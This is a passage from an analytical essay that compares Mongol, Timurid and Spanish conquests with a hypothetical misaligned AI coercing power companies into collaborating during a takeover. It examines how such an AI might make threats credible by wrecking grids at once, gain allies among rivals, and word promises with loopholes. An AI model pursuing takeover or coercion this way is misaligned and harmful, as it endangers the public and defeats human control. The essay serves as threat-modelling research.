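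People in the same city could also respond to the same news in opposite ways. Leading citizens often arranged the surrender, while poorer residents were more inclined to fight. A power company's directors and engineers could split the same way over whether to cooperate with the AI.

The Mongols' reputation did not bring quick surrender everywhere. Gurganj, the Khwarazmian capital, held out for up to four months and fought street by street, although its people could have heard that most of Samarkand's citizens had survived. The Jin dynasty in northern China held out from Genghis Khan's first attack in 1211 until 1234. Gießauf agrees with the military historian Stephen Turnbull that terror worked better in Central Asia because people there found the Mongols strange, while the Chinese had centuries of experience with nomads. An AI might also frighten people because it is strange. But the Jin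 state was also larger and better prepared for a siege, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the difference.

Separating the effect of reputation from that of military strength would require comparing similar cities that faced equally strong armies with different records, and no such comparison exists. The closest evidence is how people behaved before any Mongol army reached them. The shah's envoys visited Zhongdu, near modern Beijing, after it fell to the Mongols in 1215, and reported heaps of bones and ground greasy with human fat. Jackson cites a contemporary witness who said that many of the shah's subjects fled their homes during the two years before the invasion. Their flight shows that they feared the Mongols, but not that they were willing to submit or trusted any offer of mercy.

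On this evidence, belief in the threat took about two years to spread across Asia, from the fall of Zhongdu in 1215 until people first fled in about 1217. Belief that the Mongols would spare those who submitted seems to have spread in less than a year. The invasion began in the second half of 1219, and by the summer of 1220 Balkh, Sarakhs and Nishapur had submitted to a fast-moving Mongol force. But that force was chasing the shah and wanted little from the cities, and Nishapur rebelled within months. Its submission is therefore weak evidence that its people trusted the Mongols.

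The people the Mongols attacked also already knew what surrender meant. Jackson points out that Muslim rulers followed the rule that a city which surrendered should be spared and one taken by force could be massacred. Shah Muhammad had slaughtered people in Samarkand in about 1212 after they killed the Khwarazmians in the city and resisted his army. In 1220, cities only had to learn whether the Mongols followed this rule too.

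Some Mongol assurances lasted for decades. When the general Baiju reached Sivas, in Anatolia, in 1243, the city's judge showed him a written order and a tablet of authority that the judge had obtained from the Mongols when they conquered Khwarazm in 1221. Baiju let only a limited number of soldiers loot the city and withdrew them after three days. The documents may have helped, although Sivas also surrendered promptly and might have escaped a massacre without them.

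The Mongols treated Rukn al-Din Khurshah differently. He led the Nizari Ismailis, a Muslim sect often called the Assassins, and surrendered to Hülegü in November 1256. Hülegü received him kindly. Khurshah then sent men to dismantle his other fortresses and persuaded the castle of Alamut to submit. Once he was of little use, Möngke had him killed, and the Mongols massacred his family and the other Ismailis in their power. Hülegü's kind reception looks like a case of pooling.

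### Chroniclers and their numbers

Medieval writers put the dead at 700,000 or 1.3 million in Merv, almost 1.75 million in Nishapur and up to 2.4 million in Herat. Modern historians think these cities could have held only a fraction of those numbers. The larger figure for Merv supposedly comes from a cleric who spent 13 days counting bodies. He would have had to count more than one every second without sleeping. The Mongols supposedly killed almost everyone in Merv in the spring, then reportedly killed another 100,000 people there that November.

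False numbers could have frightened people as much as true ones, but only if people heard them at the time. Juvaini wrote almost four decades after the invasion. He served the Mongols, so he had reason to praise their mercy, although he also described terrible destruction. According to the Encyclopaedia Iranica, he must have finished his history after they made him governor of Baghdad, and he encouraged educated readers to read between the lines. The later historian Rashid al-Din was chief minister to the Mongol ruler Ghazan. Jackson notes that Rashid al-Din listed ruined cities partly to emphasise how much Ghazan had restored.

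Ibn al-Athir wrote within about a decade of the invasion, so he is a better guide to what people believed then. He had heard of a Mongol who captured a man but had no weapon. The Mongol told the man to lie on the ground, and the man lay there until the Mongol came back with a sword and killed him. Gießauf thinks Ibn al-Athir exaggerated, but the story still shows what people were willing to believe about the Mongols.

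Chroniclers probably under-reported both kept and broken promises. They had little reason to write about a town that paid the Mongols and saw them leave, and people who died after trusting a promise could not report that the Mongols had broken it. Nobody can calculate how often the Mongols kept their word without knowing which kind of case is missing more often.

### Timur at Herat and Isfahan

Timur, who conquered much of the same region in the late fourteenth century, used good treatment as well as terror to make cities surrender. At Herat in 1381, he reportedly treated prisoners well to encourage the rest of the city to give up, and it soon did. During the siege, the defenders could learn how he treated captives without waiting for news from another city, but they had only a few days of good treatment to judge by. Herat rebelled two years later, and Timur's forces put down the revolt with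 great brutality.

In 1387 Isfahan surrendered, and Timur spared it in return for a large payment. Its people then revolted and killed many of the men he had sent to collect it. He ordered a massacre that chroniclers say killed about 70,000 people. Shiraz submitted within weeks. The massacre probably contributed, but Timur's army was also close by and the ruler of Shiraz had fled.

In a well-known story about the siege of Sivas in 1400, Timur promised to shed no blood if the garrison surrendered, then buried the soldiers alive. Chroniclers may have embellished the story, but it shows why the companies should worry about how the AI words its promise. An AI that promised never to damage a company's grid could keep that promise and still take control of the grid or harm the staff.

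### When terror made people fight harder

People cite Genghis Khan and Timur because they won. A conqueror whose cruelty united his enemies and led to his defeat left a smaller empire and is less likely to be cited. Counting only famous conquerors therefore makes terror look more effective than it was.

Terror seems to have backfired on the Mongols in some cases. In 1260 the Mamluks, a military caste of former slaves who ruled Egypt, executed Hülegü's envoys and defeated a Mongol army at Ayn Jalut in Palestine. The historian Timothy May explains in Qalam's *War and Peace in the Mongol Empire* that the Mamluks expected destruction or enslavement if they lost, so they put extraordinary resources into defence. They destroyed pasture that Mongol horses would need and built a fast communication network to call up troops.

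Suppose the Mamluks saw only a 5 per cent chance that the Mongols would spare them if they submitted, and a 90 per cent chance of punishment if they resisted and lost. Even with no hope of victory, resisting would have given them a 10 per cent chance of escaping harm. A more frightening threat could have made surrender look even worse, a problem known as the assurance dilemma.

Terror was one reason the Mamluks held out, but May, in the Qalam interview, also stresses that the Mongols who ruled Persia were often busy fighting other Mongols. He says the Japanese resisted in a similar way. They expected the Mongols to return after the first invasion in 1274, so they strengthened the defences around Hakata Bay and learned to fight more as a group. Storms damaged the Mongol fleets, but he thinks these preparations also mattered. If an AI attacked some companies and then paused, the others would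 have a similar chance to prepare.

The Mamluk sultan Baybars attacked the Mongols' allies, including the rulers of Antioch and Lesser Armenia. The Mongols' promise to spare these allies did not protect them from Baybars. If governments punished an AI's collaborators, the AI would likewise have to defend them as well as spare them.

### Cortés and Pizarro as precedents for an AI

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used three conquerors to challenge the idea that an AI starting in one laboratory would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. Hernán Cortés landed with roughly 500 men and brought down the Aztec Empire between 1519 and 1521. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque won control of key Indian Ocean ports for Portugal in about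 six years.

Kokotajlo argues that the conquerors' weapons were better than their enemies' but not overwhelmingly so. In his view, military takeover is largely a matter of persuading people to obey. A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings allies who help win the next one. In the discussion, one commenter said that native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army.

Another participant suggested that steel armour had made the Spanish nearly invulnerable. Kokotajlo replied that many of the Spanish switched to Aztec cloth armour, and that they were nearly wiped out several times. When asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He did not know how many had failed elsewhere, so his argument also has a selection problem.

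Disease is a more serious objection, because it makes Cortés and Pizarro weaker evidence that a small force can defeat a healthy and united society. Smallpox killed a large share of Mexico's population during the conquest, and may have reached the Inca Empire before Pizarro did. Disease cannot explain Portuguese victories around the Indian Ocean, though, where people already had some immunity to the same diseases.

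A further reply, which bears directly on the AI's reputation, was that the peoples of Mexico were rivals who used the Spanish against the strongest local powers. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés for a few weeks in September 1519, then joined him against the Aztecs. They already wanted to defeat the Aztecs, so they could ally with him without much faith in Spanish mercy. They received favoured treatment after the conquest, which shows that collaborators sometimes benefited.

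Cooperation did not protect others. Atahualpa had his people fill a room with gold in return for his freedom, and Pizarro had him executed in 1533 anyway. The Spanish then installed Manco Inca as ruler, but abused him so badly that he led a huge revolt in 1536. Winter's *Conquest* describes a 1542 account by the priest Bartolomé de Las Casas, who said the conquistadors slaughtered mostly peaceful people. Las Casas wanted the Spanish crown to restrain the colonists and had reason to emphasise the worst, but the killing of Atahualpa alone would have made people doubt Pizarro's word.

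Native groups nonetheless continued to join Pizarro after he killed Atahualpa, many because they hated the Incas. The conquistadors' record is therefore better evidence that an AI could quickly gain allies than that it could quickly convince people it would spare them. To gain allies, it might only need to find groups that wanted its help against a rival.

### Where an AI would differ from a conqueror

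The Mongols had practical reasons to keep people alive. They spared useful craftsmen even at Merv and Nishapur, and they wanted survivors to pay taxes and fight in later campaigns. Bukhara revolted in 1238–39, and Juvaini reports that the Mongols had driven the whole population out of the city to be killed when their minister, Mahmud Yalavach, stopped them. He asked how they could destroy a city they had worked so long to restore. Ögödei, Genghis Khan's successor, agreed to pardon the city.

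People could see that the Mongols would keep needing farmers and weavers, so they had reason to expect mercy even if they did not trust the Mongols' word. The AI would need the power companies only until it had its own electricity supply, so they would be slower to believe that it would spare them permanently.

The companies also resemble the people the Mongols were least likely to spare. The papal envoy John of Plano Carpini, whom Gießauf quotes, wrote that the Mongols never spared nobles, even when they spared others. The Mongols wanted to remove anyone who could lead resistance, and they often killed garrisons for the same reason. A company that can cut off the AI's power poses a similar danger to it.

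Besieged cities also had some idea of what the Mongols wanted. Like earlier conquerors, the Mongols wanted plunder, obedience and revenge for murdered envoys, and a city could judge whether it had given them enough. People would know much less about what a misaligned AI wanted. That might make its threat more frightening at first, as Turnbull suggests the Mongols' strangeness did, but people would be slower to believe its promise to spare collaborators, because nobody could say what would satisfy it.

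The power companies would also be slower to believe both the AI's threat and its assurance that collaborators would be spared, because they would have to investigate the attacks and the offers first. The people of Samarkand, by contrast, could see who was attacking them, and at Sivas the judge could produce documents that a Mongol general recognised.

A city in 1220 also knew roughly what surrender involved, since Muslim rulers had used similar terms. There is no custom for what an AI owes a company that submits, so the AI would have to explain every promise. It could write much more precise terms than a medieval conqueror, which would reduce misunderstandings. But precise terms would not show that the AI intended to keep them, and a long contract could contain more hidden loopholes.

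Most conquerors had years to build a record. The Mongols invaded the Khwarazmian Empire four years after taking Zhongdu, and Sivas surrendered more than two decades after that invasion began. Even the rapid collapses in Afghanistan in 2021 and Syria in 2024 followed much longer periods of negotiation or local rule. An AI attempting to take over within weeks could not build as long a record, so people would be slower to believe its promise to spare collaborators.

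On the other hand, an AI could strike many places at once. Tolui reached Merv in late February 1221 and Nishapur, about 300 kilometres away, on 7 April. An AI could wreck power grids in both regions within the same hour, so it could make its threat credible much faster if investigators quickly traced the attacks to it. Sparing many companies in that hour would do far less to make its promise to spare collaborators credible.

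A misaligned AI would leave a fuller record of its dealings than the conquerors did. People in Herat may never have learned exactly what Tolui had promised Merv, but a power company could compare the AI's messages to a neighbouring company with what the AI did next. If people could authenticate the record, they would believe an AI that kept its word sooner, and they could see when one had openly broken it. Forged messages could make the record much less useful.

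Finally, cities that submitted to the Mongols could still rebel. Balkh and Herat did so as soon as they thought the Mongols might lose. Both revolts ended in massacre, but surrender was less final because a city could submit to survive the siege and wait for a better chance. The companies might have no such chance after helping the AI win, so they would need much stronger evidence before trusting it than the people of Herat needed before opening their gates.
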